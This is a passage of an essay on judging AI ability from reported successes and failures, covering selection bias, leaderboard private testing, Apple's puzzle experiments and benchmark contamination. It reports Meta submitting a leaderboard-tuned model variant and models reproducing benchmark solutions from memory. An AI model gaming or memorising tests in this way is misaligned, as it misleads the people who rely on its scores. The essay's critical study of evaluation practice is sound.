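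Wunderlich's car-wash data show both effects in real models. The same models answered in his single round and in the ten reruns, so any change between the two is mostly chance. The overall success rate barely moved, from 21% to 20%. But the 42 models that failed the first time got 24 of their 420 later tries right, so retesting only those models would show a rise from zero to 6%. The 11 that passed the first time got 82 of 110 right, so retesting only those would show a fall from 100% to 75%.

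The apparent improvement among the failures is much smaller here than in the example with 100 prompts, because most of the models that answered "walk" did so every time. The more a model's answers vary between tries, the more a retest of its failures will overstate its successor's improvement. If a model always fails the same prompts, an equally good copy will fail them too, so any fixes in the next version are real.

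The tests that Marcus and Davis published in 2020 had been selected in a similar way. Each prompt had made AI Dungeon give an unreasonable answer, yet GPT-3 got 45% of the resulting tests right that August. Some of these correct answers may be due to differences between the game's version of the model and the one they tested. Others probably appeared because some failures become successes whenever people rerun a list of them.

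Davis and Marcus dealt with the problem in their 2022 rerun by including the old successes, and they found that the newer model failed some problems the older one had solved. In 2020, GPT-3 correctly answered that if six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join, there are seven. The 2022 version answered five. Davis and Marcus pointed out that developers release a new model if it improves on average on whatever the developers consider important, and that nobody checks whether it still solves everything the old one solved.

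A proponent can accept all this and still believe that models are improving. Alexander's argument depended on average performance going up, and it did. But he couldn't tell from a list of old failures how much it had improved.

### Successes without a denominator

In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote, the mathematician Terence Tao described the proponents' version of the problem: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom add that we can't calculate a success rate from the announced solutions without knowing how many problems people gave to an AI.

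In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes these problems as low-hanging fruit. One of them, number 397, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, says that many of those solved by AI were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. One would expect this if people run a model on hundreds of open problems and report the ones it solves, since it will tend to solve those that were open mainly because few mathematicians had tried them.

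The unit distance conjecture was different, and Bloom calls its solution and two others a watershed. But three famous successes are not enough to calculate a success rate.

Published tallies don't show how often AI succeeds on open problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) examines a community wiki that tracks AI work on Erdős problems, whose editors choose what to include and don't give the number of problems attempted. It also discusses a Google project that screened 700 problems labeled "open" and reported results on 13. Dividing 13 by 700 gives a misleading success rate, because the 13 include solutions that the AI found in existing papers, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists dozens of published claims about open problems, but warns that the list shows what kinds of claims people make, not how many problems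 AI has solved.

Adamczewski and Bloom tried to measure successes against a known number of attempts. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his site, looking for those whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Five models then made one attempt at each, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. They had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, settled none.

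Adamczewski and Bloom also let Astra try again, often with more money and in different configurations. They spent over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Across all these attempts, Astra settled five of the conjectures at least once, including one that Erdős first posed in 1931. For two of the five, it succeeded in only one of three attempts. It also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, and none succeeded.

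OpenAI could announce that its model had solved five important open problems, a skeptic could reply that it solves 3% of such problems, and both would be right. The five proofs are excellent evidence that the model can do this kind of work, but the 3% success rate is better evidence of what a mathematician should expect from a single $300 attempt. That rate may still understate the model's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but fail to express it in Lean.

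The choice of benchmark also makes a large difference. First Proof, another test of research mathematics, uses questions that mathematicians had solved in their own work but never published. In its second round, the organizers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and expert referees gave at least one passing grade on seven of them. A proponent of AI's ability to do research mathematics can cite 7 out of 10, while a skeptic can cite 2 out of 68. The First Proof problems had short proofs that people already knew, whereas Bloom chose his problems partly for their difficulty. First Proof's score of seven also counts every problem that any of the four systems passed. The image bet between Alexander and Vitor was similarly generous, since one good picture out of ten was enough.

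Saxon and colleagues complained more broadly about how companies choose benchmarks. In 2024, developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept reporting results on the same few tests, including school-style exam questions and short programming exercises, although their customers were using the models for other things. Even if a company reports every score honestly, customers may learn little about how its model will handle a task such as applying an airline's refund policy.

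### Many versions, one published score

The best-documented dispute about selected successes concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns millions of these votes into a score for each model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site had let some companies privately test many versions of a model before deciding which to release. Meta tested 27 in March 2025, shortly before it launched Llama 4. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and has its own models on the leaderboard, but some were at Princeton, Stanford and MIT.

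The number of versions matters because every score is partly luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the site. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other companies' models or versions ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about plus or minus 20 points, so chance could explain the gap, but a company that could publish only the higher score would look better without having a better model.

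The effect grows with the number of tries. If a company submitted 27 identical copies and each score had a 95% margin of error of about 20 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. When the versions differ, the company gains more, since it can also choose the one that voters like best. In a second trial, two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Nobody outside Meta and the leaderboard's operators knows how much Meta gained, because the scores of its private versions are unpublished.

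LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected several of the paper's figures, including its estimate of how much private testing can raise a score. The organization, now called Arena, said that any company may test several versions and that the resulting bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the model's score provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes after release.

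As new votes come in, a lucky score drifts back toward the true one, but the rejected versions' scores stay hidden. The programmer Simon Willison thought the operators had avoided the most interesting point, that companies could submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best. He wanted the missing scores because they would show how well each company was building useful models.

New votes also can't help if the model on the leaderboard isn't the one customers get. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that was tuned to please human voters and differed from the model released to the public. In a statement quoted in Birchtree's *meta got tricky with llm benchmarks*, LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer.

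### What a fair report includes

Most of these results, whichever side reports them, would be easier to interpret if readers had the number of cases tried, the rule for choosing them, the number of runs, the exact model and settings, and some idea of how people do on the same task. The table compares four of the more careful reports.

| | Number tried | How chosen | Runs | Model and settings | Human baseline |
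|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus and Davis, 2020 | 157 tests, plus an unknown number dropped earlier | Designed to be hard, then filtered with AI Dungeon | Mostly one at each of two settings | GPT-3, settings given | None |
| Davis and Marcus, 2022 | 80 | Nearly all the 2020 prompts | One | Named version of GPT-3, settings given | None |
| Wunderlich | One question, 583 calls | Already famous as a failure | One, then ten | 53 models at default settings | 10,000 people |
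| Adamczewski and Bloom | 68 conjectures | Bloom's view of interest and difficulty | One, with extra attempts listed separately | Five models, fixed budget | None |

The number of cases tried should include pilot tests and abandoned attempts. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to do this by permanently publishing every score, including those of private versions. The selection rule is most useful if the researcher sets it before seeing any results, as Bloom did when he chose the 68 conjectures.

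Repeated runs protect against flukes like Sonar's one correct answer about the car wash, but ten runs are too few to show that a model is reliable, as Wunderlich calls the five models that answered correctly every time. A model that fails 26% of the time still has a 5% chance of getting ten right in a row.

Leaving out the exact settings can undermine a line of research. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* began when InterviewMate, an interview-coaching product, answered "drive" to the car-wash question while every standalone chatbot answered "walk". The study then looked for the part of the product's prompt that made the difference. The follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, disclosed that the prompt behind the original correct answer was not the one it tested, so the success that started the research remains unexplained.

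Adamczewski and Bloom handled a similar problem better. They ran Astra before OpenAI had published its prices and guessed about half the true cost, so the model had more to spend than they intended. They later recalculated the cost of every attempt and removed one solution from the benchmark score because it had cost $405. They also noted that Astra had planned its work around the wrong budget, which they couldn't correct.

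A human baseline can change how a failure looks. Wunderlich opens by stating that any human instinctively knows to drive, but his own survey contradicted this. He also writes that people did better than 48 of the 53 models. The number is 46 by his published scores, because seven models scored at least eight out of ten. The human success rate on the 68 Erdős conjectures was zero because Bloom chose only problems that nobody had solved.

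## What a failure shows about an ability

A complete record of attempts and settings shows how often a system fails, but not why. A student who knows the material can fail an exam by misreading the instructions, and a chess player can lose a winning position by running out of time. Concluding from a failure that a system lacks an ability requires ruling out such explanations.

### Competence and performance

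The usual terms for this problem come from the linguist Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Competence is what speakers know about their language, and performance is how they use it on a particular occasion. Distraction and limited memory affect performance without affecting competence. Someone who loses track of a sentence and says "the keys to the cabinet is missing" still knows that "keys" takes a plural verb.

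In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that researchers should make similar allowances for machines. He discusses images that look meaningless to people but that an image classifier confidently labels as a particular object. These mistakes make the classifier's vision seem nothing like ours, partly because the classifier and people are given different tasks. The classifier has to pick a label from a fixed list, while a person can answer that the image is meaningless. In an earlier experiment, Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou gave people a choice of labels and asked them to guess the machine's answer, and the participants did better than chance.

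Language models work under constraints of their own, and a model can fail at something it is able to do for several reasons:

- The wording may suggest a different task, as when GPT-3 treated Marcus's logic puzzles as ordinary prose.
- The software that prepares the text for the model may remove information that the question depends on, such as spelling.
- The full answer may be longer than the model's output limit.
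- The question may call for a calculator or a web search that the tester has switched off.
- The tester may have made a mistake.

A reported failure can come from a mistake in the testing. Early versions of *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reported that GPT-5.4, set to low reasoning effort, correctly answered only 7 of 11 questions about chains of exceptions to a rule. A later version withdrew the result because no script in the project could reproduce it, and the model scored 11 out of 11 in a careful rerun. A fault in the testing software probably caused the lower score. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, recommends treating claims about them as rough estimates, since scores can vary a lot with the wording, the available tools and the method of evaluation.

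Letter-counting is a simple example of a failure with a hidden cause. In 2024, chatbots became notorious for answering that "strawberry" contains two r's. Before a model receives text, software splits it into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. "Strawberry" might become "str", "aw" and "berry". The model then gets three numbers instead of ten letters, and the numbers don't show how many r's each piece contains. The model can only have learned this from its training data, for example from passages that spell a word out.

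A tester can check whether counting is the problem by asking the model to write the word with a space between the letters and then count. This usually puts each letter in its own token. If the model gets the answer right, it can count to three, and the original failure had to do with spelling. A skeptic can still object that the model should have spelled the word out without being told, as an unsure person would. That objection is reasonable, but it concerns the model's judgment rather than its ability to count.

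The same check applies to proponents. They can easily blame any failure on the circumstances, so a proponent who does this should name the circumstance, change it, and show that the failure goes away.

### Whether failures or successes tell more

Researchers who study language models as possible models of the human mind have argued about which results to take more seriously. According to *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023), Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman claimed in 2022 that a model's successes are scientifically more interesting than its failures. A success is an existence proof, because one neural network that learns a rule of grammar from text shows that neural networks can do so. A failure is ambiguous, because it could come from a basic weakness of neural networks or from the imperfect technology of the day.

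Kodner and his co-authors think this is backwards, partly because a model can pass a test without the ability the test is supposed to measure. One of their examples is BLiMP, a widely used grammar test that Warstadt and Bowman helped create. One set of its questions is meant to test whether a model can match a verb to its subject when other words come between them. In two-thirds of these questions the subject is right next to the verb, and in the rest it is the first noun in the sentence. A program that matched every verb to the first noun would get a perfect score without representing the structure of any sentence.

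Other fields have had the same problem. Some networks seemed to recognize skin cancer in photographs until researchers found that the networks were responding to rulers and surgical ink marks. Another test asked questions about images, with four possible answers to each. Models scored 52.9% when they saw only the answers, compared with 25% for random guessing and 65.7% for the same models when they also saw the image and the question.

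Kodner and colleagues also argue that two systems can do the same thing in different ways. Birds and jets both fly, but it doesn't follow that birds burn jet fuel. Likewise, a model that produces grammatical sentences doesn't necessarily produce them the way people do.

Shortcuts and unfamiliar mechanisms raise different issues, though. A network that relies on rulers can't detect cancer, and it will fail in any clinic that doesn't put rulers in its photographs. A jet does fly, even though it flies very differently from a bird. Kodner and colleagues care about the difference between birds and jets because they want to know whether language models explain human language. Someone who only wants to know what a system can do has to watch for shortcuts but can ignore whether the system works the way a human does.

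Warstadt and Bowman's argument applies to claim (b), that this way of building AI will never do X. One genuine success refutes that claim, while one failure barely supports it. Kodner and colleagues accept the point about failure, writing that no model is perfect and that a single network's failure can't rule out neural networks as a class. They consider failures informative about "this particular model, in this particular learning setting", which is close to claim (a), that this system cannot do X today. For (a), a failure counts as evidence once someone has ruled out other causes, and a success counts only if no shortcut could have produced it. The two arguments are therefore mostly compatible.

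A failure that persists through decades of improvement is better evidence for (b). Children learning English, German and Spanish put regular endings on irregular verbs, as in "feeled", in about 5% to 10% of cases. They rarely make the opposite mistake of treating "wing" like "sing" and saying "wang". Neural networks of the 1980s did not reproduce this pattern, and Kodner and colleagues report that far more accurate modern networks still don't. They suspect a problem with neural networks in general, but allow that a future architecture might solve it. But their evidence is about whether networks make the same errors as children, and an engineer who wants correct past tenses has no reason to want those errors.

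Claim (c), that this system is not AGI, depends largely on whether AGI has to work like a human mind. If it does, no list of successes can refute (c), because each success might come from some other mechanism. If AGI only has to do what people can do, a success counts against (c) whatever the mechanism, provided the ability extends beyond the test.

### Judging machines by human standards

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf use the term anthropocentric bias for ways in which human standards can hide a model's abilities. Evaluators may overlook something that hampers a model but not a person, such as the splitting of words into tokens. They may also deny that a model has an ability because it doesn't use the human method. A model that gets the right sums by a strange procedure is still adding. Kodner and colleagues don't make this mistake when they ask whether a model explains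 human language, but a skeptic would make it by using their argument to deny that models can write grammatical English.

People also make the opposite mistake and read human abilities into fluent output. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did better than about 88% of test takers on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. If a person gets that score, we can assume they can count the letters in a word and will notice that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. These abilities go together in people, but we can't assume that they do in a language model. For the same reason, a model's failure on a question that any child could answer doesn't show that it will fail on harder ones.

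Alexander used his five-year-old as a human baseline to argue that an error doesn't prove an ability is missing. Such a comparison works only if the person and the model are tested under the same conditions. It isn't fair to compare a person using pencil and paper with a model that has to answer immediately, or a model that can run programs with a person doing arithmetic in their head.

A human baseline is no help when people want a machine because it doesn't make human errors. If a calculator gave 54 as the product of 7 and 8, nobody would excuse it because schoolchildren often give the same answer. A language model that replaces a clerk can reasonably be compared with clerks, but if it replaces a spreadsheet, its owner will expect it to add as reliably as the spreadsheet did.

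### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, a paper from Apple set off a public argument about almost all of these issues. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. They worried that standard math tests might be in the training data, so they used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise without changing the rules.

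| Puzzle | Task | Length of the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ᴺ − 1 moves: 31 for five disks, 255 for eight, 1,023 for ten |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (N + 1)² − 1 moves: 24 for four of each color |
| River Crossing | Take N actors and their N agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 crossings for three pairs |
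| Blocks World | Restack N blocks in a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Grows roughly in proportion to N |

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model based on R1. They report using 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, and they allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A program checked every move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

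On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and on larger ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. Claude was nearly perfect at Hanoi with five disks, but the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight. In River Crossing, most models collapsed at three pairs. The models also began to write less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which they collapsed, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", which comes close to claim (b).

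Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiments were at fault. Lawsen ran the tests for the reply but credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. One objection was plainly correct. In the larger River Crossing puzzles, Shojaee and colleagues had used a boat for three people, which makes the puzzle unsolvable for six or more pairs, and they had marked models wrong for not solving it. They later removed those puzzles but pointed out that the collapse at three pairs had happened on a solvable puzzle.

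Lawsen also argued that the models were running out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 takes about 82,000, which is over the limit. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks. An early draft of Lawsen's reply assumed that models write out the full list again after every move, in which case they would reach the limit at six or seven disks, very near the actual collapse. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this, and in the corrected version Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit.

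Lawsen then suggested that the models were choosing to stop early, and quoted one that had cut its answer short "to avoid making this too long". This probably explains some failures, but a model that only stopped early would leave an incomplete list of correct moves, and the models also made wrong moves. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 (the revised Apple paper gives both figures).

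Lawsen's most interesting test was to ask models for a short program that solves Hanoi with 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy", though Lawsen gives no exact figures and admits to running too few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data, and compared the request to a student asking to use software in a calculus exam. The reply is fair if the question is whether a model can solve an unfamiliar puzzle. But writing out a thousand Hanoi moves is a poor test of that too, because anyone who knows the method can find each move with almost no thought, so the task mainly tests whether a model can follow a long, dull procedure without making a mistake.

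When Marcus wrote about the Apple paper that June, he granted that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. He thought this was irrelevant, because people invented computers to do tedious calculations reliably, and an AGI ought to do them at least as well as a computer does.

### Later runs of the same puzzles

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times at each setting. To avoid long answers, they gave the model the current position in the Tower of Hanoi and asked for only the next few moves, then repeated this from the new position. The model still failed consistently at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They struggled with as few as four disks, often making legal moves that shifted the same disks back and forth.

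Dellibarda Varela and colleagues concluded that the failures came partly from limits of the model's reasoning and not just from the length of the answer. However, their method leaves another explanation possible, because a mistake at any stage still ruined the whole attempt, and a small chance of a mistake at each stage could add up to almost certain failure.

On River Crossing, the model did very well once all the puzzles had solutions. It had little trouble with a two-person boat, which can get at most three pairs across, and it reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. The abstract reports success with "over 100" pairs, but the experiments stopped at 100. Solving the 100-pair puzzle is less impressive than it sounds, because one pair can stay in the four-person boat and bring the others over in turn. This takes 197 crossings and never separates an actor from their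 agent. The hardest puzzles were those with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where no such routine works. Shojaee and colleagues had given the four-person boat as a reason for leaving out the larger puzzles, since it changes what the puzzle tests.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation based on accumulating slips. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to decide how much weight to give each earlier token. In a long string of similar tokens, such as digits or disk numbers, it gives a little weight to the wrong ones. Raju and Netrapalli propose that these small errors build up with the length of the task, and that the model outputs a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula for the accuracy a on a task of length c is

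a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where r is the noise per token, q is roughly the number of ways in which an answer can plausibly go wrong, and γ and Γ are standard mathematical functions. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). Suppose r is 0.0001. Accuracy is then 98% on a task of length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. A graph of these numbers would look like a sudden collapse, although nothing happens at any particular length except that the errors have grown a bit larger.

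They tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. (Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which makes the two Gemini models.) The prompt in their version of Hanoi explained exactly how to work out each move, but accuracy still collapsed as the formula predicts. The formula also fit most of the other tasks well, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, possibly because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they told the model which method to use, the formula fit.

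Shojaee and colleagues also found that giving models the method doesn't prevent the collapse, and they took this as a sign of a deeper limitation in following logical steps. Raju and Netrapalli argue instead that if the prompt already contains the method, the model has nothing left to reason out, so its failure can't be a failure of reasoning. The disagreement is partly about whether reasoning includes carrying out a known method accurately.

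Shojaee and colleagues ran R1 at a temperature of zero to check whether the random choice of words caused its failures. They write that it failed at roughly the same points. This is true of Hanoi, where it collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, but not of Blocks World, where it collapsed at four blocks without the randomness and lasted until 30 with it. Even without the randomness, R1 can make the kind of error that Raju and Netrapalli describe, because the most probable token can be wrong.

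Raju and Netrapalli also have some direct evidence. They rewrote a multiplication prompt so that each digit carried a label for its place in the number, which should make it easier for the model to attend to the right digits. Flash then did better than it had before, and better than the stronger Pro model did with an ordinary prompt. A check like this can show that a failure was one of performance. Their curve alone is weaker evidence, because a version that treats the small errors as unrelated fits about equally well.

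*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. MAKER asks a language model for one move at a time and takes repeated votes on each move until one answer is far enough ahead. Whether this refutes the claim that language models can't solve large Hanoi puzzles depends on whether the claim is about the model alone or the model together with the code around it. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) use the word "harness" for the code that surrounds a model and controls how it runs. The model in MAKER would be very unlikely to write out a million correct moves by itself, but the model and its harness together produced them.

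The experiments strongly support a version of claim (a), namely that the models of early 2025 could not reliably write out long Hanoi solutions on their own. They give much less support to the claim that there is a fundamental barrier to reasoning. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well collapse at a different puzzle size or not at all.

### When the cause of a failure doesn't matter

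The cause of a failure matters when the question is whether a system has some ability, but much less when the question is whether it can work unsupervised. If a hospital's software gives a patient the wrong dose, the harm is the same whether the model can't do arithmetic or the tokenizer split the number in an awkward place. A proponent who answers "it can do this, but the prompt was confusing" has defended the model's competence but conceded that it wasn't reliable with that prompt.

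Even rare errors can make a long task very unlikely to succeed. A model that gets 99.9% of Tower of Hanoi moves right has only a 36% chance of finishing the ten-disk puzzle without a mistake. With 20 disks, a model that makes one error in 100,000 moves would succeed about once in 36,000 attempts. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* uses this argument to explain why a model working alone will almost surely fail at a long enough task in which every step has to be right.

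Lawsen objects that such calculations ignore a model's ability to adapt, and MAKER shows that a system can correct errors as it goes. But voting works well only if the errors differ from one run to the next. It would not have helped the 33 models that wrongly answered "walk" in all ten of Wunderlich's reruns of the car-wash question. Each step in Hanoi also has a definite right answer, while errors in handling insurance claims or writing legal contracts may be much harder to check.

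It takes a lot of testing to show that failures are rare. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 times therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and the result applies only to tasks similar to those tested.

Results can also change from one run to the next. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), researchers gave models 30 engineering problems that a careful engineer should reject as flawed. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them in three runs, but only 12 in a later one. A company that had seen only the first three runs might have let the model check designs by itself, expecting it to miss at most a quarter of the flawed ones rather than the 60% it missed in the later run.

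## The "God of the gaps" argument: from fixed failures to future ones

A test of one model shows only what that model does. Proponents who accuse skeptics of a "God of the gaps" argument are making a claim about later models, and they base it on what happened to earlier failures. In full, their argument has four steps:

1. Skeptics called certain failures of earlier systems fundamental, and later systems fixed them.
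2. Today's failures are of the same sort.
3. So later systems will fix today's failures too.
4. So today's failures are no sign that current systems lack some essential ingredient of intelligence.

The first two steps are premises, the third is a forecast, and the fourth is a claim about current systems. Alexander's hype cycle supports the forecast, but he did not take the fourth step and granted that Marcus might still be right that these systems lack a kind of intelligence.

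### Scores since 2025

Three benchmarks supply much of the recent evidence that failures get fixed.

| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0%, May 2025 | 92.5%, July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 |

The ARC Prize Foundation runs the two ARC benchmarks. An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions, so a player must discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 games, while the best of four leading models scored 0.37%. The Foundation later revised the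 best launch score to 0.50%. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a collection of math problems from the research organization Epoch AI.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores rose in a few large jumps. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% about three months later. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer Alberto called the new score both scandalously bad and scandalously good, and wrote that if the trend continued, models would max out the benchmark by the end of the year. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on September 3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 had also risen, but more slowly. ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the top commercial model of 2025, at 37.6%.

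The scoring rule for ARC-AGI-3 makes some of these jumps look bigger than they were. The score for a level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1, where the human number comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that finishes every level but needs three times as many actions gets 11%, and one that needs a quarter more actions than the human gets 64%. So a model can go from 11% to 64% without winning any game it used to lose. The launch scores are different. The Foundation planned to stop a model once it had used five times the human number of actions, and a level finished at that point is still worth 4%. A model that scored half a percent was therefore failing most levels outright.

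Test settings also caused part of the gap. In the Foundation's original setup, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a rerun in which the model kept its reasoning and summarized older parts of the game instead of cutting them off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%. That is nearly a fivefold increase, but OpenAI's title gives a threefold one, so the two numbers may not come from the same set of games. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, ruled out software built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use. In the Foundation's September tests, Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden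 reasoning.

Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and released a revised set in June 2026, with 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50, so the two scores in the table come from different sets of questions. The errors can't explain most of the rise, though. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems were faulty and the 2025 model had been wrongly marked incorrect on all of them, its true score would still have been under 50%.

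Even with these allowances, the improvement is large and fast enough to support most of step 1. But step 1 also includes the claim that skeptics had called the failures fundamental, and the benchmarks don't show that. ARC Prize presents its tests as measures of the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and expects to replace them as models improve. A high score means that the gap the test measured has closed, but it refutes only people who had predicted that the gap would last.

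### Faulty tests and leaked answers

Benchmark scores overstate some improvements. The best-known case is SWE-bench, which has models fix real problems in open-source software and runs each project's own tests on the fixes. Companies usually reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems checked by people, where the top systems were scoring around 80%. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these results.

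*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes an OpenAI audit of 138 problems that a strong model often failed. OpenAI found serious flaws in the tests or problem description for 59.4% of them, and some tests rejected working code. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, presumably because both the benchmark and the software are public.

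Landgrebe, a mathematician and AI entrepreneur, and Smith, a philosopher, use the audit against proponents. The memorized solutions do support their case, but the faulty tests mostly count against skeptics. About 82 of the 138 problems were flawed, so a skeptic who had cited those failures as evidence of a weakness would often have been blaming the model for a bad test. The flawed problems also make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. If an able programmer would fail most of them, a model could hardly score much above 84% without having memorized solutions, so any points beyond that might come from memorization.

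A newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, includes private code that companies could not easily have used for training. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it was released, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith admit that the new tasks are also longer and harder, so the two scores don't show how much of the drop is due to contamination. They still conclude that the old score was "to a material degree" a product of training and of quirks in the tests, which is more than the comparison can support.

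To detect contamination directly, some researchers hide one of the wrong answers to a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. A question has many possible wrong answers, so knowing the subject helps little, and a model that supplies the exact wording has probably seen the question before. But a review of 55 studies, which Landgrebe and Smith also cite, found no detection method that works reliably for every kind of contamination.

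Contamination may explain a correct answer to a published question, but not a proof of a conjecture that nobody had settled. An AI could not have memorized a solution to the unit distance conjecture, because none existed. The same is true of the five Erdős conjectures that Astra settled, unless somebody had already solved one of them without the mathematicians in the field noticing.

### Asking the question in a new way

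Writing new examples is the most practical way to find out whether a model has learned to solve a kind of problem or only the answer to a famous example. Suppose earlier models got 20% of the questions of some kind right, and a new model correctly answers the famous one. The developers may have patched that question, in which case the model will always get it right but still get only 20% of the others. Or the model may have learned to solve the whole class, in which case it will get, say, 95% of the questions right.

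The correct answer to the famous question only slightly favors the patch, because it was certain if the developers patched the question and 95% likely if the model solved the class. Ten new questions are much more informative. Nine right answers are about 77,000 times as likely if the model has solved the class as if the developers patched the question. If the model gets two right, the patch is by far the better explanation. Six right would fit neither explanation well and would suggest that the model had improved without becoming reliable, which is common in practice.

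The new questions have to be as hard as the old one, or the tester will have the same difficulty as with SWE-bench Pro. They should stay private until the test is over. Some should also have the opposite answer. A model that has learned to answer "drive" whenever a car wash comes up will pass Kevin's question and many variants of it, but it will fail if someone says they left their car at the car wash this morning and want to pick it up.

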